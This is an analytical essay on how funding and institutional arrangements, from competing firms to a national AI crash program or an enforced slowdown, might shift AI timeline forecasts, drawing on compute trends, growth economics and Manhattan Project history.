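# How much funding and organization decide when advanced AI arrives

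## What a timeline forecast assumes about who does the work

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the work of a professional programmer. Most forecasters extend current trends in computing power, research effort and test results. Few of them say who will pay for the work or who will run it, though the date may depend on both as well as on how difficult the technology is. The United States built the atomic bomb in a few years with an enormous budget and an army general in charge, and people have asked ever since which other long, costly and technically uncertain projects would finish sooner if they were funded and run the same way.

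### Dates, milestones and inputs

A timeline forecast spreads probability over the dates when AI might reach a stated level of ability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives such forecasts from three members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Each forecasts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" level, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

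| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The middle column shows the medians, which newspapers usually quote. The outer columns are at least as informative. Kokotajlo's early and late dates are about three years apart, while Lifland's are more than forty years apart, though the two work together and use the same model.

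Forecasters have defined many milestones, each a stated level of ability. The AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher, which comes after its Automated Coder, is a system that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Later still comes "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, preferred a milestone they call AIR-10, a system that speeds up the research of leading AI teams tenfold. In the test they describe, some teams would work for ten weeks without modern AI and others for one week with the new system, and judges would compare the results without knowing which was which. They deliberately count only progress in algorithms and model designs toward the tenfold gain, though buying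 more chips may bring AIR-10 nearer.

Forecasters date AI milestones by looking at the inputs to AI development. The input they can measure best is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 operations. A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need about 16 million years to do that many. Another input is research labor, the work of the people, and now also the AI systems, that design and run experiments. This work produces the third input, better algorithms, which reach the same ability with less compute. Many models multiply the size of the training run by the efficiency of the software to get "effective compute", so an algorithm that is ten times as efficient counts as much as a training run ten times as large.

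None of these inputs grows by itself. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists reasons why their growth might slow, including limits on chip production, energy, recruiting and investment. Investment, at least, depends on people's decisions, and the compute trend depends a good deal on investment as well as engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold. If nothing else changed, the largest training run's share of new chips would double every year.

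For now that gap can continue, because much of the world's AI compute sits outside the leading companies. Epoch AI attributes the fast growth at Anthropic and OpenAI to their revenue and funding, which let them add compute faster than the world as a whole. Once they hold a much larger share, their growth would depend more directly on total chip production, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Extending the fivefold trend therefore assumes that private companies will keep raising enough money from customers and investors to enlarge their share.

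### The condition in the small print

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will more likely than not arrive during 2027. They also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. A report from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, changed their minds most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the current acceleration.

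The 2027 forecast is conditional on there being "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In an appendix to the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the three forecasters admitted that they had never settled whether they were predicting when milestones would actually appear or when they would appear if nobody slowed progress. Their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but they had hardly thought about them, and some had assumed there would be none. They decided that future forecasts would assume "things going as fast as is technically feasible", which they consider more informative than guessing how likely each kind of slowdown is.

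That is a defensible choice, since the odds of a political decision are difficult to model. But the new wording, "as fast as is technically feasible", is still broader than what the forecasts measure. Taken literally, it would include a government that outspent every company and put all the best researchers in one building, and none of the evidence comes from such a world. METR's estimate concerns one private company with its current budget. One of the August methods for dating the Automated Coder extends the leading AI company's revenue until it reaches a level that the forecasters associate with that milestone, so the method could not be applied to a government laboratory that sold nothing. The forecasts fit a narrower condition, in which the present companies carry on, funded roughly as they are now, and nobody stops them.

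The forecasts have changed a great deal while that condition stayed the same. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by August it was November 2027. The group attributed these shifts to new evidence and improvements to its model, and there had been no change in who funds or directs the work.

In *AI 2040*, a fictional scenario by the same group, the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at virtually everything) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the plan would spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The ten-year difference is an assumption of the story, which the group presents as a recommendation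 and not a prediction, so it is not evidence that a slowdown would work or last. It does show how large an effect these forecasters think institutions could have. By comparison, the medians in their August table are at most 26 months apart.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND. They say their analysis largely takes for granted that current investment and scaling will persist, but add that this might not happen, for reasons including technical problems, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. They would like forecasters to ask how timelines change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

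### What an institutional regime can change

An institutional regime is a lasting arrangement of who funds, directs and may stop AI development. Examples include competing private firms, a government-led project and a legally enforced slowdown. People arguing about these regimes tend to conflate several ways a regime could change when advanced AI arrives. It helps to separate them because one can change without the others.

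The most obvious assumption is the size of the budget. A crash program spends far more than the cheapest schedule requires in order to reach a defined goal sooner. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, but a crash program doesn't have to be run by a government. With capital spending near $1 trillion a year, private firms may already be running one, although much of that money buys equipment for serving customers rather than for developing new models.

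A regime also determines how far resources are pooled. Suppose three companies have equal amounts of compute and each trains its own model. Merging them adds no money or chips, but it allows a single training run three times as large. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the merged project would be about eight months ahead. This estimate is rough, and the gain happens only once. Merging might also mean that fewer ideas are tried, since three separate companies might have tried three different ones.

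Management is harder to measure. It covers who picks the research directions, how many approaches the project pursues, whom it can hire, and whether researchers may talk to colleagues elsewhere. Management can stay almost the same when the state takes control. Anderson-Samways and Delaney count a project as government-led if the government decides when to start and stop developing the model and also acquires the finished system. Officials need not choose the data or the training settings, and a private company can carry out the training. Their scenarios include a consortium of laboratories, a single contractor, a government laboratory, a nationalized company and legal compulsion. All of these are national projects in terms of control, but a researcher's daily work would be quite different in each.

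Finally, a regime determines whether someone may stop the work. This power can exist without a national project. Anderson-Samways and Delaney give the example of a president who receives daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but never does. Their definition of a national project excludes this case because the government does not acquire the model.

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability appears in a jurisdiction, and proposes several ways to do it. A government could order a temporary pause or let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. It could also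 require companies to use, for instance, 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. This compute rule could restrain frontier development even while a company's revenue grew, because much less of its budget would go toward advancing the frontier.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that policymakers should develop ways to pace automated AI research, but notes that poorly made rules could let a government slow everyone except a favored company. Research would then be slower overall and more concentrated in one company, and it isn't obvious how that would affect when advanced AI arrives.

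### The build date and the economic date

Two people can disagree about AI timelines because they are predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when people use it widely and, later, when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right.

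American manufacturing took two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power to show gains across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so AI may not take as long. Forecast dates also depend heavily on which event is being forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Some of that gap comes from the wording of the questions, since asking about the same milestone in two different ways can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

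The question of funding and organization is about the build date, when a system with the stated ability first exists. The later dates matter mainly because they affect funding. Companies pay for the next training run partly with revenue from the last one, so a regime that kept AI off the market could also delay the build date unless someone else paid.

There are four competing views on whether funding and organization change when advanced AI arrives. Some people think technical difficulty and the world's total effort set the pace, so changing who is in charge makes little difference. Advocates of a national crash program think a government could bring the date forward by spending more and pooling scattered resources. Others think how laboratories choose and run projects matters more than how much they spend. And some think competition among private firms is already the fastest arrangement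 available, so a government takeover would be more likely to delay advanced AI than to speed it up. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how much extra money can speed up a single project, why some famous crash programs worked and others didn't, whether funding rules change what researchers produce, and which shortage is holding AI back now and who could relieve it.

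## The view that technical difficulty and total effort set the pace

On the simplest view of AI timelines, advanced AI will arrive once people have done enough research and bought enough computers, and it hardly matters whether a ministry, a university or a software company funds and runs the work. People who hold this view can accept that money matters, as long as they think a new system for funding and organizing research would change the world's total effort less than its supporters expect.

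### An equation for technical progress

Economists who study long-run growth have an equation that fits this view well, the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors that fit on a chip, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. S is research effort, and the constant θ converts effort into progress. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values the gain is smaller. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a fixed number of researchers could improve the technology by the same percentage every year. At higher values, that percentage falls as the technology advances.

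The equation does not include who funds the research, so a researcher who leaves a university for a company adds the same amount to S before and after the move.

If effort stays constant, the time T needed to get from level A₀ to level A₁ is

T = (A₁^β − A₀^β) / (β · θ · S^λ)

Effort appears only in the denominator, so the time is proportional to 1/S^λ. β helps decide whether a job takes ten years or fifty, but it has no effect on the fraction of that time that extra effort saves. That depends on λ alone. For a job that would take ten years at the current level of effort, the results are:

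| λ | Years with twice the effort | Years with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

At λ = 1, finishing sooner doesn't change the total research effort needed, since ten times the effort for a tenth of the time comes to the same amount. At λ = 0.3, finishing in half the time takes five times as much total effort.

Nobody knows the right value. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found no consensus among economists, one of whom had even considered a λ above 1 because researchers might help each other more than they overlap. They used 1 themselves and checked their results with 0.75. They also suspected that λ is lower in the short run than in the long run. Anyone who tried to double a field's research within a year would run into duplication and a shortage of talent, and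 a gradual increase should suffer less from both. A crash program is a sudden increase, so the lower rows of the table are probably the more relevant ones. (The equation describes a whole field. How much extra money speeds up a single project is a separate question with its own evidence.)

The table also overstates how much crash programs can speed things up, because it assumes that effort would otherwise stay flat. Effort in AI is growing very fast. Suppose it doubles every nine months, and a government makes it ten times larger overnight and keeps it ten times above the old trend. Effort would then always be at the level it would otherwise have reached two and a half years later, so the program can't bring the date forward by more than two and a half years, whatever the value of λ. Doubling the effort would gain at most nine months.

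### What happened to chips

Bloom and his colleagues wanted to know how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. They calculated each field's research productivity by dividing its yearly rate of improvement by the number of researchers that its R&D spending could hire.

Computer chips are their best-known case. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or 35% growth a year. Bloom and colleagues measured the research effort behind this by adding up R&D spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers. Effort rose 18-fold while the rate of improvement stayed the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. The fall is eightfold under their most conservative count of chip research spending and 26-fold under a broad one.

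"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports falling research productivity in nearly every area it covers, including crop yields, new drugs and most of the listed companies in its sample. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold.

Chips have the lowest β of any field with a clear reported decline in research productivity, 0.2 against 3.4 for the whole economy. β measures how much harder the work gets per unit of improvement, and chips improved so much that their β is low even though their research productivity fell faster than the economy's. At 0.2, each doubling of the transistor count takes about 15% more research than the one before, while at 3.4, each doubling of the economy's productivity takes more than ten times as much as the one before.

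These numbers also give a rough idea of how much the extra effort sped up progress. If the chip industry had kept research at its 1971 level (and λ is 1), it would have needed until 2014 to reach the transistor counts it actually reached in about 1991. Effort therefore mattered a great deal, but who supplied it seems to have mattered less. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, and firms that were important then, such as Fairchild, are no longer well known. Chips kept improving at the same rate as the leading firms changed.

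Bloom and his colleagues mention that many people in the industry treated the two-year doubling as a target. If firms spent whatever it took to meet that target, the steady rate was partly the result of successful planning, and a less determined industry might have progressed more slowly.

### Crash programs and ripe problems

The Manhattan Project is the obvious objection to this view, because a government decided that it wanted a very difficult technology quickly and got it. People who think difficulty sets the pace usually answer that scientists had already done the basic work, and what remained was mostly a matter of money and engineering. On this account, a government that tried the same thing in 1920 would have failed.

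The atomic bomb project began under the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran American civilian research for the war. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the office chose its projects. The office mostly left basic research alone. James Conant, one of its leaders, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis, and that in wartime "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". Vannevar Bush, who ran the office, favored the bomb over advanced rocketry because he thought it had "a better chance of being developed during this war".

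Bush picked wartime projects that looked as though they could finish in time, so their speed partly reflects his choices. This selection weakens them as evidence for crash programs. The malaria program shows the difference between a long search and a project that could finish quickly. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds on animals, but chloroquine, the best new drug they found, arrived too late for the war. American troops relied on atabrine, which was already on sale before the war, so the agency's researchers had only to establish that it was safe and effective.

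In *Technology policy and global warming*, Mowery, Nelson and Martin criticize calls for a "new Manhattan Project", mainly because the Manhattan and Apollo projects each had one technical goal and one customer, the government, while clean energy has to suit millions of buyers. They come closer to the ripeness argument in a footnote about the search for an HIV vaccine, where they quote other researchers who think a centralized mission makes sense only "when the way forward is relatively clear". *Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012) repeats the contrast between Manhattan and Apollo, which ended when they met their goals, and problems that need long-term support.

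The medical data also give some support to ripeness. Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity for two measures of cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. They suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find before they get harder. The standard equation can't represent this pattern because it uses a single fixed β. The same money would have bought less progress in 1975 than a decade later.

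Still, ripeness is a matter of degree, and it is much easier to judge afterwards. The bomb wasn't entirely ripe. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938, and Gross and Sampat point out that the wartime agency paid for fundamental research on it despite an uncertain timetable, because the possible payoff was so high. Scientists were still settling some of the basic questions while the factories were being built.

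The ripeness argument is also awkward to use about AI now. Sarewitz and Nelson proposed in *Three rules for technological fixes* (2008) that R&D is most likely to solve a problem when it improves a standard technical core that already exists. Their example was vaccination, and ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* quotes them as saying that its core came from trial and error helped by folk wisdom, without basic research. AI arguably has such a core too, since developers get better results by training large neural networks with ever more computing power, though no one has a full theory of why. If that is enough to make a problem ripe, the ripeness argument explains why a crash program for AI would have failed in 1960 but gives little reason to expect one to fail today.

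### AI trends and the change of funders

University researchers trained many of the best-known AI models of the early 2010s, but a few very rich companies now train nearly all the largest ones. If the source of funding made a big difference, the rate of progress should have changed visibly around the time companies took over, and such a change is hard to find.

In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Filan asked Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, in 2024 why training compute grew so smoothly. Compute for notable models was growing about fourfold a year, and Sevilla said the question kept him awake at night. In about 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, had written a story describing the next few years, in which he guessed that the largest training run by 2024 would take 5×10^25 operations. Epoch AI's figure was the same when Filan looked it up, though Sevilla warned that it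 could be off by a factor of five.

Training compute has kept growing at a similar pace since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

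The trend is not perfectly straight. The computing power of newly sold AI chips surged in 2023, just after ChatGPT showed investors that there was a market, and has grown more slowly since. So a sudden change in willingness to pay did show up in the data.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives what may be the clearest example of continuity, because it covers a single organization. It estimates how much compute OpenAI used for research and training in each year from 2018 to 2025, partly from the tax forms OpenAI filed as a nonprofit. Over those years OpenAI went from a small research laboratory to a business with hundreds of millions of users, while its compute grew at a roughly constant percentage rate.

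An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues related this growth to the growth of compute through the idea production function, measuring effort by the compute that companies use for experiments. They concluded that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute growth halves, time horizon growth halves too.

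They checked one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use much the same algorithms and differ mainly in size, so comparing them shows the effect of compute alone. Time horizons rose with training compute at about the same rate in both families over a roughly 10,000-fold range, with some leveling off among the largest models. Two families is a small sample, and they don't treat the result as decisive.

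The model also leaves out human and AI researchers, on the assumption that compute is the bottleneck. That simplification was reasonable in 2025 but looks weaker now, given METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress. This does little to weaken the broader view, because research done by AI is another form of effort, and Anthropic sped up without any change in who was in charge.

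A better reason to be careful with the smooth trends is that they contain no example of a government taking over a working industry or ordering it to slow down. They cover a very different change, in which companies took over from universities because the technology had started to work and they were willing to spend more on it. This seems to fit a common pattern described by Foray, Mowery and Nelson, in which public money pays for early research and private money takes over as a technology gets closer to the market, at a time that is hard to predict. The trends show that progress can stay on course when a richer funder replaces a poorer one at about the moment the work becomes too expensive for the poorer one.

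### Who decides the total

A smooth trend in compute is largely a trend in spending. Sevilla estimated that each year, hardware got about 35% better per dollar while training compute grew fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, better hardware accounts for only about a fifth of that growth. Longer training runs and less precise arithmetic explain some of the rest, but the main factor was that companies kept spending more.

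Sevilla guessed at two reasons why companies increased spending so evenly. They may want to learn from each training run before they risk a much larger one, which could go badly wrong. They also gain by waiting, because better methods make the same result cheaper. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, cost perhaps $100,000 to train in 2019, and five years later the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent for about $700. If Sevilla is right, a government laboratory would have the same reasons to scale up step by step. This is about the best support in the compute record for the view that the funder doesn't matter.

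But a funder can still choose to spend less. Whitfill and his colleagues ran their model with OpenAI's own projections of its spending up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. They call the scenario mainly illustrative, and the compute-only assumption may well exaggerate the delay. Both cases assume the same company and the same technical difficulty, and only the spending differs.

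The weak point of this view is that its equation takes S as given, when in practice people decide it and institutions determine who those people are. The equation shows that organization is unimportant only if total effort would be about the same under every regime.

Total research effort might be about the same under some ways of funding and organizing AI. Bloom and his colleagues think research on chips grew so fast because demand for better chips did, which made it worth paying for more researchers even as each one achieved less. Demand for AI would attract money in much the same way under any system that let companies sell it, and if one company dropped out, its rivals would have good reason to take over its customers and staff. A merger of two American laboratories, for example, probably wouldn't change the world's total effort very much.

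Other regimes would change S a lot. A government-led project that sold nothing would depend on legislators for its funding, and might get more than the companies spend now or much less. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a determined government could in principle give frontier research several times as much compute before chip production became the limit. An enforced slowdown would be meant to reduce S.

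Adding all research effort into a single total assumes that researchers are organized so that they learn from each other. If two laboratories keep all their results secret, each works from its own, lower A with its own, smaller S, and both will make many of the same discoveries. λ is supposed to capture that duplication, so its value probably depends on how freely people share results and who coordinates their work.

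The equation also implies that cutting effort by a given factor adds more time than raising it by the same factor saves. If λ is 0.3, ten times the effort shortens a ten-year job by five years, while a tenth of the effort lengthens it by ten. If λ is 0.5, the gain is about seven years and the delay about 22. Someone can therefore believe both that no government could bring advanced AI forward by much and that an agreement that actually cut the world's effort could delay it by a decade or more.

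## The view that a national crash program would bring the date forward

Supporters of a national crash program agree that total effort drives progress in AI. They think a government could raise that effort well above what competing companies supply. It could spend more, pool resources, and use its legal powers to get chips and electricity ahead of other customers.

### The calls for a Manhattan Project

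The most official call for such a program is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The Commission, a 12-member body that advises Congress on relations with China, put it first among 32 recommendations. It asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. Leading AI, cloud and data center companies would do the work under multiyear government contracts. The goods they need would get a "DX rating", the Defense Department's highest priority for orders, which requires suppliers to fill them before others.

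The Commission's reason was competition with China, but its own findings only partly support that reason. It described the two countries as "neck-and-neck" in emerging technologies as a group, but found the United States ahead in advanced AI chips, total computing power and AI models. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, by a freelance journalist in The Obsolete Newsletter, called the evidence threadbare. The Commission gave no specific investment strategy, as Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, so its proposal can't be turned into an estimate of time saved. None of the public items in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) repeated the request, although one item, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified.

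Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a bolder case earlier in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that an American government AGI project would be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The government's relationship with the laboratories would resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing rather than literal nationalization, and he expected superintelligence by 2030.

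Aschenbrenner bases one argument about speed on the atomic bomb project. The physicist Leo Szilard, who saw early that a bomb was possible, believed that slow officials had delayed the project by at least a year. If he was right, a government's full attention might shorten such a project by a year.

Most of his other reasons have little to do with speed. He thinks startups can't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should control a weapon as powerful as superintelligence. Some of his remedies, such as constant monitoring of staff and work in secure rooms, would slow research down. He also imagines officials debating whether to delay a training run by three months to check that it is safe.

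He also describes his main claim as a prediction about what governments will do. In his account, they step in because private laboratories have nearly built AGI already. The project therefore starts only when advanced AI is close, and it can shorten only the last stretch. He leaves open whether the project would be competent, which he considers perhaps the most important uncertainty.

### What an Apollo-sized budget would buy

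Berg and Ho (2025) give the most explicit estimate of how much time a crash program could save, in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for Epoch AI. They imagined the US government starting a project that takes over private AI computing resources and spends as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan or Apollo programs did at their peaks. They assumed ample political support, and neither recommended nor predicted such a project.

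At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today. Apollo-era NASA reached 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho used the larger figure for three years:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Spend 80% of $244 billion a year on hardware | $195 billion a year |
| Buy for three years, with chips 30% better per dollar each year (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) | As much as $779 billion would buy at first-year prices |
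| Multiply by 2.2×10^10 operations per second per dollar | 1.7×10^22 operations per second |
| Double it, because chips work twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers | 3.4×10^22 operations per second |
| Run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) | 3.0×10^29 operations |
| Count only 40%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data | 1.2×10^29 operations |

The result is about 5,700 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which Berg and Ho thought would be about two years ahead of schedule.

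The size of that lead depends on how fast companies' training compute grows. If it grows fourfold a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025, companies would reach 1.2×10^29 operations in mid-2029. If it grows fivefold, they would reach that level around the end of 2028. A government run of that size at the end of 2027 would be roughly 11 to 18 months ahead. The lead would be the full two years only with a larger run, of about 3×10^29 operations, and fourfold growth.

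Because compute is growing fourfold a year, doubling a program's budget extends its lead by only six months. The difference in lead between a Manhattan-sized and an Apollo-sized budget is therefore only half a year.

### Chips that companies would buy anyway

Berg and Ho also made the estimate a second way, from the number of chips American companies were likely to own. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion after depreciation. They projected that American companies would spend another $230 billion a year on average by extending the trend in revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Together, the existing hardware and the projected spending were equivalent to 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

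They wrote that these chips could perform about 3×10^29 operations in 100 days. At the 40% utilization they used in the first calculation, the chips would perform about 1.9×10^29, close to their main conclusion of 2×10^29.

The second calculation shows that little of the money in the first would be new. The Apollo-sized budget is $244 billion a year, and companies were already on course to spend about $230 billion. Berg and Ho's government project gets ahead mainly by taking chips that rival companies would otherwise own and using them all for one training run.

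Berg and Ho estimated that the run's 27 million chips would also need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 GW. They assumed a single site, which is the hardest case because a run spread across several sites can draw on several power plants. They started from the 10,200 watts that a server with eight H100s uses, added 10% for cooling and other overheads, and assumed that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. They also assumed 40% utilization, and their total works out only if they multiplied the power by that figure.

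That last step is doubtful. A chip still uses a good deal of power while waiting for data, so one working at 40% of its theoretical speed draws far more than 40% of its maximum power. Without that step, the project needs about 18 GW. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that chips equivalent to 15 million H100s needed over 10 GW, which would mean at least 18 GW for 27 million.

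Berg and Ho concluded that power would not be a bottleneck for a while. Companies had planned 8.8 GW of new gas plants for 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, to get equipment sooner. But a single 18 GW site would need all of that capacity and about as much again, and plants larger than 3 GW have historically taken about five years to build. The government could divide the training run among several sites, but using one site looks much harder than Berg and Ho suggested.

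### How much compute there is to pool

Berg and Ho calculated what would happen if the government only combined existing resources, without speeding up power construction or devoting a larger share of the chips to the biggest run. The largest project would have four to five times as much compute, which is a lead of 12 to 14 months if compute grows fourfold a year.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long chips sit unused after they are sold. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but use much of it to recommend videos, place advertisements or, in Google's case, serve cloud customers.

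Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has separate estimates for five laboratories. OpenAI comes first with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.6 million, Anthropic with 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory with 1 million and xAI with 0.6 million. The uncertainty is large, and DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Using the middle estimates, the gain from pooling depends on how much the government takes:

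| Compute in the project, end of 2025 | Millions of H100 equivalents | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Lead if compute grows four- to fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 3.5 | 2 | 5–6 months |
| Those three plus Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory | 6.1 | 3.5 | 9–11 months |
| All AI chips operating worldwide | about 16 | 9 | 16–19 months |

Berg and Ho's figure of about a year is therefore reasonable for a project that takes over all five laboratories and some of the chips outside them. Merging only the three independent companies would gain about half as much time. No government could take over all the computing power in the last row, which includes Chinese chips and the computers that run much of the internet's advertising.

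A government that took over all of the laboratories' chips would also have to replace the lost revenue. OpenAI, for example, used roughly half its compute in 2025 to serve its products, which have around a billion users.

Companies can also pool chips without the government. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two developers together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and reach about 80% within five years by quadrupling theirs every year while the world's total triples. If they split that 80% evenly, a national project that merged them and took in every other chip would have only 2.5 times as much compute as either had alone.

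That smaller multiple might still save a lot of time. If chip production then limited the two companies to doubling their compute each year, having 2.5 times as much would give a lead of about 16 months. A crash program would save more time once private growth had slowed.

### From a larger run to an earlier milestone

Doing a larger training run sooner doesn't necessarily bring a milestone such as the Automated Coder forward by the same amount of time. Companies already choose to make their runs much smaller than they could. At 40% utilization, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed about 1.2×10^28 operations in 100 days, 24 times as many as it took to train Grok 4. But companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

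Berg and Ho's two-year lead equals a factor of 16 in compute at fourfold annual growth, and pooling provides a factor of only four or five. Most of the rest comes from putting nearly all the chips into one run, which a private company could also do if it thought the result was worth it. Researchers might learn less during the 100-day run, because they would have few chips left for testing new ideas.

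Better algorithms also shorten the lead. Suppose each year algorithmic progress makes every operation three times as useful and training compute grows fourfold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. A run 16 times as large as its rivals' would be two years ahead in training compute but only about 13 months ahead in effective compute.

Berg and Ho warned about serial bottlenecks, steps that must be done one after another. Before a very large training run, engineers test the method on smaller runs to find out what fails at each scale. Berg and Ho suggested that this was part of the reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train and needed much more human effort than expected. The project they described would have to increase the scale about a thousandfold in two and a half years.

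Their schedule also leaves little room for installation. The calculation uses three years of purchases and ends in 2027. New chips can take about three months to install, and the run lasts 100 days. A run using chips bought at the end of 2027 would therefore finish around the middle of 2028, which alone removes about half a year from the lead.

They named two more problems. The first is a war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. A war might give the government its reason to start the project but also cut off the supply of chips. The second is that a government buying chips on this scale would drive up the price. This seems the lesser problem. The cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the government had to pay 30% more for its chips, it would lose about a quarter of the compute, or two to three months of progress.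 It would lose more progress in a shortage that it couldn't quickly relieve by paying more.

### What companies have built since 2025

Private companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year worldwide, about four times the Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year in Berg and Ho's crash program. Not all of that goes toward new models, but a government that replaced private spending with the crash program's budget would now be reducing total spending.

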